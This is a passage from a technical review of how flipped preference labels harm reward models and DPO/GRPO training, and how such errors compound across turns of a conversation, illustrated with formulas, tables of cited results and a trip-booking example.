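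In these experiments, adding 10 percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by up to 30 points, but losses of 20 points or more occurred only at flip rates above 40%. Below 30%, the same increase lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the data requirement by 1.8, while raising it from 40% to 45% multiplies it by 4. Training still helped slightly at 45%, with win rates above 50%, but it made the policy worse than the starting model when the labels were completely random.

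At equal flip rates, the three types of noise did similar harm. That is surprising, because two of them produce errors mostly on pairs of replies close in quality, where choosing the wrong one should do little harm. Part of the reason may be that a win rate records which output scored higher but not by how much, so it counts a slightly worse summary as a full loss.

Gao, Alon and Metzler then tried three remedies. A stronger KL penalty (a higher β) generally didn't help and sometimes hurt on summarization, perhaps because it further limits a policy that the flips have already limited. The formula for learned gaps implies that, at a flip rate of 20%, DPO's ideal policy can multiply the odds of the better reply by at most 4^(1/β), which is 16 at their standard β of 0.5 and 4 at β = 1. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization,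 did significant harm.

The third remedy, confidence filtering, worked for some kinds of noise. It discarded pairs whose true scores were too close for a confident choice. A threshold of 80% confidence, or a gap of about 1.4 points, removed more than half the pairs but still raised win rates when most errors were in pairs with similar scores. Filtering didn't help with random flips, which are just as common among the remaining pairs, and a threshold of 99% left too little data. Because the filter used the true scores, which developers don't have, these gains are probably close to the most such a filter could achieve. All these results concern label noise, not multi-turn training.

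Newer models show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues flipped labels at random on top of the errors already in the data, and GPT-5 compared the results with replies from the starting model. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 20 replies. To test DPO, they used the trained policy's own replies. The results for ordinary, uncorrected training on Anthropic's helpfulness data were:

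| Model and method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 20% added | Win rate, 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

The second 20 points of flips hurt performance more than the first in every row, and in all four of the corresponding summarization tests. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, the three columns would represent total flip rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. The drop from 35% to 45% would then be about 9 to 12 points, which is less steep than in the older study, although the two studies used different judges and models. For Qwen, the replies picked by the reward model trained with 40% added flips lost to the starting model's default reply more often than they won. These experiments also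 did not involve multi-turn training.

### Accuracy can hide the damage

Researchers often test a reward model by counting how often it gives the preferred reply a higher score. Because random label flips preserve the order of scores, this test can miss much of their effect.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy. The researchers concluded that all four datasets were robust to noise, and that performance hardly changed until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

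That conclusion is too optimistic, because random guessing is already right 50% of the time. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its lead over guessing. Llama2-7B had the worst result, keeping only 78.9% of its accuracy on Anthropic's data. If its accuracy had started at 65%, it would have ended at about 51%.

Shen and colleagues' more useful finding is that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased, as the formula for random flips implies, rather than reversing. They moved fastest on Anthropic's data and on votes from the LMSYS comparison site, and Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with. Calibration error, the average mismatch between a model's predicted confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on one dataset when they flipped 30% of labels.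 A lower error does not necessarily mean a better reward model, because a model that gave every reply a 50% chance of winning would score zero on their version of this measure without distinguishing good replies from bad ones.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) directly measured the gap in scores between preferred and rejected replies. On Anthropic's data, flipping 10% of labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. But its average gap had halved by the time 16% of labels were flipped. For a larger model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%. The formula predicts that small gaps halve at 25% and a gap of 3 at about 15%, so it fits the small model fairly well, but the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than predicted. One possible reason is that the formula describes a fully fitted model, and real training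 stops earlier.

Noise also made the small model rely more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score grew from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Labels that are half wrong contain no evidence that longer replies are better, so the correlation must have come from the network or the training procedure.

Wu then used each reward model to choose among up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the selection helped, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. Yet every reward model's own scores for its chosen replies rose as it had more replies to choose from, even at 50%, because the maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who monitored only those scores would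 see improvement even when there was none. However, the judging model was trained on Anthropic's original labels, which are themselves noisy, and selecting among finished replies is only a proxy for training a policy.

### When errors depend on the content

Most real errors are partly systematic. The flip formula still applies to each pair, but ε can vary with the kind of pair. If judges are wrong on more than half of the pairs of some kind, the reward model learns the wrong order for that kind, and more data of the same sort only reinforces the error. In the trip conversation, this would happen if most judges overlooked the wrong dates whenever a reply had a tidy layout.

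A reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even if no kind of pair has a flip rate above 50%. Suppose judges compare each of two travel plans, A and B, with a poor plan C, but never with each other. A is truly 2 points better than C, and B is 1.5 points better. If A is long and hard to check, and 30% of the labels on A against C flip while none of the labels on B against C do, the learned gaps over C are 0.63 for A and 1.5 for B. The reward model then scores B above A, although judges mostly chose the better plan in both comparisons.

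Im and Li remark that their guarantee would still hold if each label had its own flip rate, with the average rate replacing ε, but that can't be true in general if the rate depends on the content. If 80% of the labels are wrong for half of the prompts and none are wrong for the other half, the average is only 40%, yet most labels for the first half favor the wrong response.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested errors of this kind. They built a rule that selected pairs by features such as the replies' length and how predictable their text was, and then reversed every label the rule selected. On HH_Golden, an Anthropic dataset whose preferred and rejected replies are easy to tell apart, they trained a policy with 1 billion parameters using ordinary DPO and measured its accuracy on clean test pairs:

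| Labels flipped by the rule | Accuracy | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Accuracy stayed close to the share of labels that the rule did not flip. This would be expected if the policy had learned the flipping rule along with the real preferences and so got the same kinds of pairs wrong in the test. Random flips at these rates should have left accuracy much higher on such an easy dataset. The win rate fell by 53 points with only 10% of labels flipped, far more than in any experiment with random flips.

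On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, accuracy fell steadily, but the win rate dropped to 56% with 20% of labels flipped and then rose to 65% with 30%. Xu and colleagues trained the rule to reach each target rate, so it may have selected different kinds of pairs each time. They also used a larger training set when they flipped no labels, which makes the change from no flipped labels to the lowest flip rate hard to interpret on this dataset. The experiment tested only label noise, and only on single replies.

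Wu's results suggest that errors on close calls can do substantial harm. Wu flipped 30% of labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest score gaps or those with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the small model's predicted winner on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were flipped. Flipping half of all labels at random changed 44%.

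Reversing the close pairs did so much damage partly because Wu reversed *all* their labels. Arbitrary choices would largely cancel out, whereas a complete reversal consistently trains the model to prefer the worse response. The much smaller damage from reversing the clear pairs is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues show that the usual loss produces the largest updates on labels that the model confidently contradicts, so a reversed clear pair should have a strong effect. Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. Until others repeat the experiment, the safest reading is that errors on close pairs are harmless only if they go in both directions about equally often.

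Wrong labels are also hard to find when each pair has only one label. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and one reply is known to be one point better than the other. If the label favours the worse reply, the chance that it was flipped is only 40%, because ordinary Bradley-Terry variation produces many such labels too. With a gap of 3 points, the chance rises to 83%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that when flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even a method given the true gap Δ will misclassify at least 1/(1 + e^|Δ|) of them, or 27% at a gap of 1. The paper's guarantee of finding every flip among n labels requires every gap to exceed log n by some margin. For 160,000 labels, about the size of Anthropic's dataset, every gap would have to be more than 12 points, at which a judge would prefer the worse reply only about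 six times in a million.

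## How errors build up from turn to turn

Over a conversation, errors may cancel out or get worse with every turn, depending on how they arise. A developer who adds up scores for single turns also adds up the errors in those scores. If wrong labels make the policy write worse replies, those replies become the context for later turns. A reward model may also judge whole conversations less accurately than single replies, even when its training labels are correct.

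### Adding up scores

Take a conversation of H turns in which each turn gets its own score. Let the error in each score have mean zero and variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two turns. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are H variances of s² and H(H − 1) covariances of ρs², so

variance of the total error = s²H(1 + (H − 1)ρ)

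For five turns and s = 1, the standard deviation of the total is 2.24 if the errors are independent, 3.87 if ρ = 0.5, and 5 if all five turns share the same error.

The error in the total therefore always grows with length, but the true difference between two conversations may grow faster. Suppose one conversation is better than another by half a point at every turn, and the errors are normally distributed with s = 1. Comparing a single turn from each picks the better conversation 64% of the time. With five turns and independent errors, the true gap is five times as large but the noise is only √5 times as large, so the comparison is right 79% of the time. If each conversation has one error that affects all its turns, the noise also grows fivefold and the figure stays at 64%. Extra turns can also make the comparison less accurate. If the better conversation is better at only one of its five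 turns, as when the only difference is the wrong dates at turn 2, independent errors in the other four turns lower the figure to 56%.

A shared error distorts the comparison between two conversations only when it favours one of them, for instance because one assistant writes longer replies and the judge likes length. If the judge instead gives every reply an extra point, and each conversation has five replies, both totals rise by five and the difference between them stays the same.

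By the same formula, averaging H scores with correlation ρ reduces noise as much as averaging H/(1 + (H − 1)ρ) independent scores. At ρ = 0.5, the scores from five turns are equivalent to about 1.7 independent scores, and this number never exceeds two, however long the conversation is.

Counting wrong labels can make the problem look worse than it is. At a flip rate of 20%, five independent turn-level labels include at least one error 67% of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. But if all five labels address the same question, such as which of two assistants is better, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If a single misunderstanding flips all five labels together, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

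A vote also can't correct the label on a particular turn. Only one of the five labels applies to the dates at turn 2, and the four correct labels on other turns don't offset its error. To average out that error, a developer needs labels on similar turns in other conversations.

### Bad replies as context

A policy trained on wrong labels changes the conversations themselves, an effect that adding up scores from finished conversations leaves out. The usual analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the recordings contain only situations the expert got into. In a racing game, one of their test cases, an expert who never leaves the track provides no examples of how to get back onto it.

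Let m be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice at a given turn, measured on the expert's recordings, and let each bad turn cost at most 1. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at turn h then spoils that turn and all later ones, H − h + 1 in total. If the learner has the same chance m of erring at every turn, the expected loss is at most

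m(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = mH(H + 1)/2

If m is only an average over turns, the mistakes may all fall at the first turn, where each spoils the whole conversation, so the general limit on the loss is mH². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this as a theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that the loss does grow this fast in some problems. They write ε for the error rate, meaning the rate of mistakes by the policy rather than the rate of flipped labels.

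The limit improves if m is the learner's error rate in situations that the learner reaches. Let u be the most that one departure can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Suppose the learner handles the first h turns and the expert handles the rest. Giving the learner one more turn adds at most u, and only if the learner departs from the expert on that turn, which has probability m on average. Going from no turns by the learner to all H turns therefore adds at most umH.

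If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few turns, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to H. If one mistake can spoil everything that follows, u may be as large as H, and the loss can again grow as H². In the trip conversation, wrong dates at turn 2 do little harm if the assistant can still correct them. But if it has already bought a non-refundable flight, then at turn 3 even a perfect assistant couldn't undo the damage.

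With a 2% error rate per turn, the expected number of bad turns is:

| Turns | Each mistake spoils only its own turn | No mistake is ever repaired | General limit, mH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 8 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 50 |

When mistakes are never repaired, doubling the length of a short conversation multiplies the loss by about 3.5. This growth has to slow eventually because the number of bad turns can't exceed the total number of turns. At 50 turns, the general limit no longer excludes any possible loss.

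The quadratic growth also depends on adding a loss for each bad turn. If the whole conversation gets a single reward between 0 and 1, as in the trip example, the loss can't exceed the chance of making at least one mistake, which is at most mH.

Ross and colleagues proposed training the learner on situations it reaches itself. The learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in each of those situations, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The equivalent for an assistant is to have judges compare replies in conversations that the current policy wrote. This removes covariate shift, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. The theorem defines the expert's answers as correct, so it guarantees only that the learner will come to act much like the expert, including making similar mistakes.

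Fixed recordings may also limit learners less than the older theorem suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed learners that minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the expert's choice, as language models usually do when they imitate examples. They proved that the loss can grow in proportion to H even on fixed recordings if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner uses the same parameters at every turn, and the learner can represent the expert exactly. Under these conditions, the learner also gets more information from longer recordings, which the older analysis didn't account for.

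In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall didn't grow with the number of steps, H, once rewards were on a common scale. Simplified experiments with language generation mostly gave the same result. But if the expert's choices vary, growth with H² can be unavoidable. Good conversationalists vary their replies, and random mistakes in an expert's recordings also add variation.

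All these theorems concern imitation. For training on rewards, Gao and colleagues proved a limit for a policy that trains over N rounds on its own conversations. Its shortfall against a comparison policy is at most of the order of

H/√N + H√(C_s · C_y · q)

Here q is the mean squared error in the policy's implied differences between Q-values. C_y is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability of giving a reply and that of the policy in training, and C_s is the largest such ratio for whole transcripts up to some turn. The limit may grow faster than in proportion to H, because C_s may also grow with H. A transcript's probability is a product over its turns, and the user's contributions cancel in the ratio, which leaves the product of the ratios for each reply. If the comparison policy can be twice as likely to give a reply at each turn, it can be 16 times as likely to have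 produced a certain transcript by the start of turn 5, after four replies.

Gao and colleagues also took the reward model as given, so the rewards in their theorem are that model's scores. Under the theorem, a policy can get very high scores and still learn whatever mistakes the labels introduced into them.

### From a flip rate to mistakes per turn

A flip rate of 20% doesn't mean that the policy gives a bad reply 20% of the time. The formula for learned score gaps connects the two quantities in a simple case. Suppose that at every turn the reference model gives a good reply 80% of the time, and that the good reply is truly 3 points better than the bad one. With β = 1, random flips and unlimited data, the best policy multiplies the reference model's 4-to-1 odds by the exponential of the learned gap:

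| Flip rate | Bad replies per turn | Five good replies in a row | Ten good replies in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 94% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 82% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 70% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 14.8% | 45% | 20% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowers performance by less than 6 percentage points on a single turn but by 24 points over five turns. The labels do the same harm on each turn, but the policy has more opportunities to make a mistake over five turns, and the example assumes that any mistake ruins the conversation.

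Real conversations can go better than the table shows because an assistant can correct some of its mistakes. They can also go worse if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting models' histories. The researchers gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, set what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

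Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Length alone had little effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain why. For models that answered directly, removing the history reduced the effect, while asking them to check their work didn't eliminate it.

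Errors also compounded in runs without invented histories. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models when answering directly, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, more than half would have been free of mistakes for 68 turns.

This is good evidence that a bad reply can harm later replies by staying in the context. It doesn't show that wrong labels have this effect, since the researchers planted the errors at test time and didn't train anything. The task, adding numbers, also gives a user no chance to object.

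Something similar seems to happen in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify the turns of 150 WildChat conversations. Haiku flagged roughly 14% of turns as ones where the assistant had relied too heavily on its own earlier replies. In one case, the assistant carried settings from earlier code into a later program that used a different method. In another, it repeated an invented fact about a novel. The researchers reviewed some of the flagged turns, which can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, so the true rate could well be higher.

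One remedy is to remove the assistant's earlier messages from the context. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks, this helped less the more the user's next message depended on what the assistant had said. In the trip conversation, removing those messages would delete the wrong dates from turn 2 but also the plan from turn 4, so the traveller's "book that one" would make no sense.

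### How much worse models do over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the overall decline on six tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarization. They split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. For example, the user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mention how many snowballs he can make in an hour. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower than they did with the full instruction. When the researchers put the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions didn't cause most of the decline.

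Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each instruction ten times. The 90th-percentile score, their measure of what a model can do on a good attempt, fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled.

A follow-up experiment suggests that this loss probably doesn't build up gradually. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 31 instructions, split into two to eight pieces. Both models did much worse with two pieces than with one, but further splitting made little difference. If each turn had added a similar chance of error, eight pieces should have been much worse than two. The result fits better with models committing to an answer early. The researchers observed that models guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too soon, and then stuck with it.

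They also had the user repeat all the information in a final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same information in one message with no earlier conversation. The remaining 14-point gap therefore probably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers.

The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. This seems to contradict the result for Qwen3, but the tasks differ. In the adding task, each message contains a complete instruction, and a model can recalculate the total without relying on its earlier answers. When the instructions are split across messages, the model lacks some of the information until the last one. The reasoning models also wrote replies about a third longer than the others, and longer replies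 tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning may keep a model's earlier mistakes from affecting its later answers, but not stop it from guessing before it has all the information.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. The researchers found simulation errors in under 5% of the conversations they checked. They expect real conversations to go worse, because the simulated user always supplied everything the assistant needed.

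Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, tested newer models and removed the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes. They had GPT-4 write all the earlier replies. The final request made sense by itself, so they could compare a model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request alone. An AI judge compared both with GPT-4's answer to the single request, and also compared the model's two answers with each other:

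| Model | Win rate against GPT-4, in conversation | Win rate against GPT-4, single request | Conversation answer beats the model's own single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5% | 88.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 47.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 52.4% | 60.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9% | 49.7% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 16.3% | 40.2% |

The gaps are much smaller than those Laban and colleagues found, and Qwen 3 8B even did slightly better against itself in conversation. This is unsurprising because these conversations never require the assistant to combine information from several messages. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, wrote the earlier replies instead, the scores of six versions of a small Olmo model changed by at most two points. But weaker replies are not necessarily wrong, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the models would cope with a serious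 mistake.

Graf and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on synthetic conversations. Adding 10,000 of them to its DPO data raised the win rate against its own single answers from 35.0% to 40.9%. Adding the same conversations cut down to one turn still raised the rate to 38.9%, so most of the gain came from having more chat data. In the comparison with GPT-4, the one-turn data helped with single requests far more than with conversations, which widened the gap between them.

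The researchers labeled preferences for this training by assuming that the stronger of two models had written the better reply, for example GPT-4.1 over GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than by using a judge. That assumption is probably right most of the time, but they don't report a flip rate. Neither paper varied label quality, so the declines they found can't be attributed to label noise. A model trained on perfect labels for single replies might show the same declines.

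### Reward models and whole conversations

A reward model that scores conversations badly can misdirect the policy's training even if every label is correct. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*. The models had up to 7 billion parameters, and one of the ten was an average of three models. For every prompt, the researchers sampled 256 replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 grade them. A reward model's score was the average grade of the quarter of replies it ranked highest, divided by the average grade of all the replies. Choosing at random gives a score of 1.

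In a last-turn test on 100 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the reward models scored between 1.032 and 1.063. Perfect selection would have scored 1.184, so even the best reward model achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

For a multi-turn test, Chen and colleagues took 20 pairs of related questions from MT-Bench. Llama answered both questions in each pair, and GPT-4 graded the two answers together, giving somewhat more weight to the second. Several of the reward models did no better than random selection, and some did worse. Starling-7B did best, as it had on the helpfulness prompts. The researchers plotted these results as curves without giving exact scores.

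Averaging three reward models worked about as well as the best of the three on the helpfulness prompts, but it didn't help on the conversations. The variance formula suggests that shared errors were the reason. The three models probably had many errors in common, because they all started from the same base model and trained on the same Anthropic comparisons with slightly different settings.

The experiment shows that good performance on last-turn comparisons doesn't guarantee good judgment of whole conversations, but it used only 20 pairs, and the conversations had only two turns. It also doesn't separate the effect of the extra turn from that of question difficulty, because MT-Bench includes mathematics and reasoning questions that may be hard for these reward models in any format. Grading answers to the same questions both separately and in sequence would better separate the two effects.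 The experiment also didn't vary the flip rate.

### Varying the flip rate and the number of turns together

A brief search found no experiment that varied both the flip rate and the number of turns, though one may exist. Researchers who study label noise usually vary only the flip rate. *CompassDPO* (2026), for example, flips 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and finds that every training method it compares gets worse as the rate rises. Xu and colleagues also varied the flip rate, but they used single replies. Researchers who study multi-turn performance vary the conversation without knowing the quality of the labels.

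The missing experiment would train policies on conversations of one, two, four and eight turns at several flip rates, keeping the total number of labels the same. Researchers could then test each policy's final reply twice, once after its own earlier replies and once after a transcript with no mistakes. If wrong labels harm the final reply mainly through mistakes in earlier replies, the effect of the flip rate should grow with conversation length in the first test but not in the second. Some runs could flip each turn's label independently, and others could flip all the labels in a conversation together. At the same overall flip rate, any extra harm in the second group would come from the errors occurring together.

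## Why credit is harder to assign across turns than for one reply

A developer who rewards whole conversations still has to work out which turns to encourage and which to discourage. A single long reply poses a similar problem, because one score covers hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) notes that giving every token the same credit is crude but works for shorter outputs.

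The model writes all of a single reply, so researchers can stop it at any point, feed the partial text back in and see how else it might have continued. A conversation also includes a user, whose responses between turns the model can neither control nor fully predict.

### One advantage for every turn

GRPO is a convenient example because its formula is so simple. The policy produces a group of conversations from the same opening request, and each conversation i gets a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

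Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean adjusts for how easy the request was, and dividing by the standard deviation puts different requests on a common scale. Every token of an output shares the same advantage (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025, *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*). In a five-turn conversation, GRPO therefore applies the same Aᵢ to all five replies.

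Suppose that a group contains four attempts at the trip, and that the judge then wrongly marks the second one as a success:

| Conversation | Dates at turn 2 | What happened later | True reward | Advantage | Reward with one wrong label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Correct booking | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Wrong | Nobody corrected the dates | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong hotel at turn 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
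| 4 | Wrong | The assistant corrected the dates at turn 3 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

Even with correct rewards, training makes the wrong dates in conversation 4 more likely, because the trip ended well, and the right dates in conversation 3 less likely. These two mistakes happen to cancel the two correct updates, so the group as a whole provides no training signal about dates.

The wrong label reverses the update for all five turns of conversation 2 and changes its size for the other fifteen turns. Turn 2 was balanced before, but now the advantages of the two replies with wrong dates add up to +1.15 and those of the two replies with right dates to −1.15, so the group trains the policy to get the dates wrong.

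*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for the advantage when rewards are 0 or 1. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) also shows that the size of the advantage depends only on how the group divides into successes and failures. However serious the assistant's mistake, a lone failure gets −1.73 in a group of four and −3.87 in a group of 16. A conversation wrongly marked as the only failure therefore gets a larger negative advantage in a larger group, although in a group of 16 it counts for only a sixteenth of the average.

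When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This is common in small groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of the logged groups in one run with groups of four produced no update. That run used a GRPO variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, on tasks with checkable answers rather than dialogue. At the trip example's 84% success rate, half of all groups of four would consist entirely of successes. If 20% of rewards flipped at random, 59% of those all-success groups would produce an update anyway, usually by penalizing one or two correct bookings.

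Random mistakes of this kind average out over many groups. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs when a grader makes errors. If the grader mislabels good and bad outputs at the same rate ε, the gap is (1 − 2ε)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. At an 84% success rate, flipping 20% of rewards lowers the gap from 2.7 to 1.3. Good outputs still get higher advantages on average as long as the grader does better than chance. This result covers label noise on whole outputs and does not address how to divide credit among turns. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses estimated error rates to correct the rewards.

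### How little an outcome reveals about one turn

Misplaced credit also averages out, but this takes many conversations. In the trip example, the right dates lead to a correct booking 90% of the time and the wrong dates only 60% of the time, so over enough conversations the right dates will get higher advantages. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that someone who sees each step but gets feedback only on the outcome has to infer whether a step was correct from differences in the outcomes that follow.

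Other turns obscure those differences. In the trip example, half of all failed conversations had the right dates at turn 2 but failed for another reason. The user's response also varies, so the same reply with the wrong dates can lead to a reward of 1 if the traveller notices the mistake and 0 if not.

Credit is even harder to assign when a later turn repairs an earlier mistake. Ding and colleagues observed this problem in mathematics tasks, where a model can revise its reasoning after it sees the output of its code. They add that attempts with a wrong final answer may still be partly right.

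A rough calculation shows how much repairs matter. Suppose that the policy gets the dates right 80% of the time, and that a developer looks only at outcomes until the difference in success rates is twice its standard error. The right dates always lead to success 90% of the time. The table varies how often the conversation succeeds after the wrong dates:

| Success rate after the wrong dates | Conversations needed, no wrong labels | Conversations needed, 20% of rewards flipped |
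|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 180 |
| 75% | 190 | 680 |
| 85% | 1,200 | 5,600 |

The better the assistant becomes at repairing a mistake, the more conversations it takes to detect the mistake from outcomes. A mistake that the assistant usually repairs lowers the success rate less, but it still annoys the traveller, and a reward of 0 or 1 for the booking doesn't measure that annoyance.

A judge who checked turn 2 directly could spot the wrong dates in a single conversation. But judging turns one at a time can miss the benefit of the budget question at turn 1, because that benefit appears only at turn 4. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, make a similar criticism of preference training on separate steps, which they call myopic because it can't trace a later success or failure back to an earlier decision. A reward for the whole conversation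 does include the budget question's benefit, but mixes it with the effects of everything else that happened.

### Later turns start from different places

GRPO compares the replies in a group, which all answer the same request at turn 1. By turn 2, the assistant has said different things in each conversation and the users have answered differently, so the replies are no longer directly comparable. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about emotional support, where the user's feelings at each turn depend on the assistant's earlier replies.

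Suppose conversation A reaches turn 4 with the right dates and a 90% chance of success, while conversation B reaches it with the wrong dates and a 60% chance. The assistant then gives a careless plan in A, which lowers the chance to 80%, and a careful reply that checks the dates in B, which raises it to 75%. The true advantages of these replies are −0.10 and +0.15, but A is still more likely to succeed, so comparing final rewards will tend to favour the careless plan.

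This error also averages out over many conversations, because careful and careless replies both occur from each starting point. Until then, it adds noise that a comparison of single replies to one prompt doesn't have. The remedy is to compare each reply with the value of its own starting point, V(sₕ), rather than with the group average, which requires estimating V(sₕ).

### Estimating the value of a turn

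One option is to train a value model, also called a critic, to predict the final reward from the transcript so far. If it predicts a 60% chance of success before B's reply at turn 4 and 75% after it, the difference estimates that reply's advantage.

A value model can also limit the damage from a single wrong label. If developers calculate advantages from the change between successive predictions, a wrong final reward directly changes only the last turn's advantage. The error affects earlier turns only through the value model's training, which also uses thousands of other conversations. But if 20% of rewards flip at random, the model will learn success rates of 74% and 56% instead of 90% and 60%, so the estimated advantages shrink even when the model fits the data perfectly.

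Errors in the value model also make credit harder to assign. Developers often train its prediction at one turn partly on its prediction at the next, so an error at a later turn can spread to earlier ones. If the model overrates conversations in which the traveller sounds cheerful at turn 4, it will also overrate the earlier replies that tend to make travellers cheerful. This error doesn't cancel out in the advantage, as it would if it affected all possible replies at a turn equally. Developers can avoid the chain of predictions by training on final rewards instead, but this makes each training example noisier. Zhang and colleagues say that errors in value models can accumulate over long conversations, although they don't measure this.

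Researchers can also return to a turn and continue the conversation from there many times. Zhang proves in the survey that this can measure credit without bias. The researcher has to restore the same state before trying each reply, and keep the later policy, scoring method and sources of randomness the same. The average difference in reward then estimates how much better one reply is than the other.

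The main drawback is the extra computation. Generating eight continuations from the start of every turn requires 120 extra replies and 40 extra rewards for a five-turn conversation, and 1,680 extra replies for a 20-turn conversation. Eight continuations are also too few, because at a success rate of 84%, the average of eight rewards has a standard error of 0.13, about twice the +0.06 advantage of the right dates. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the computation by continuing simulated conversations for at most three turns. From turn 1 of the trip conversation, that would reach the plan at turn 4 but not the booking at turn 5.

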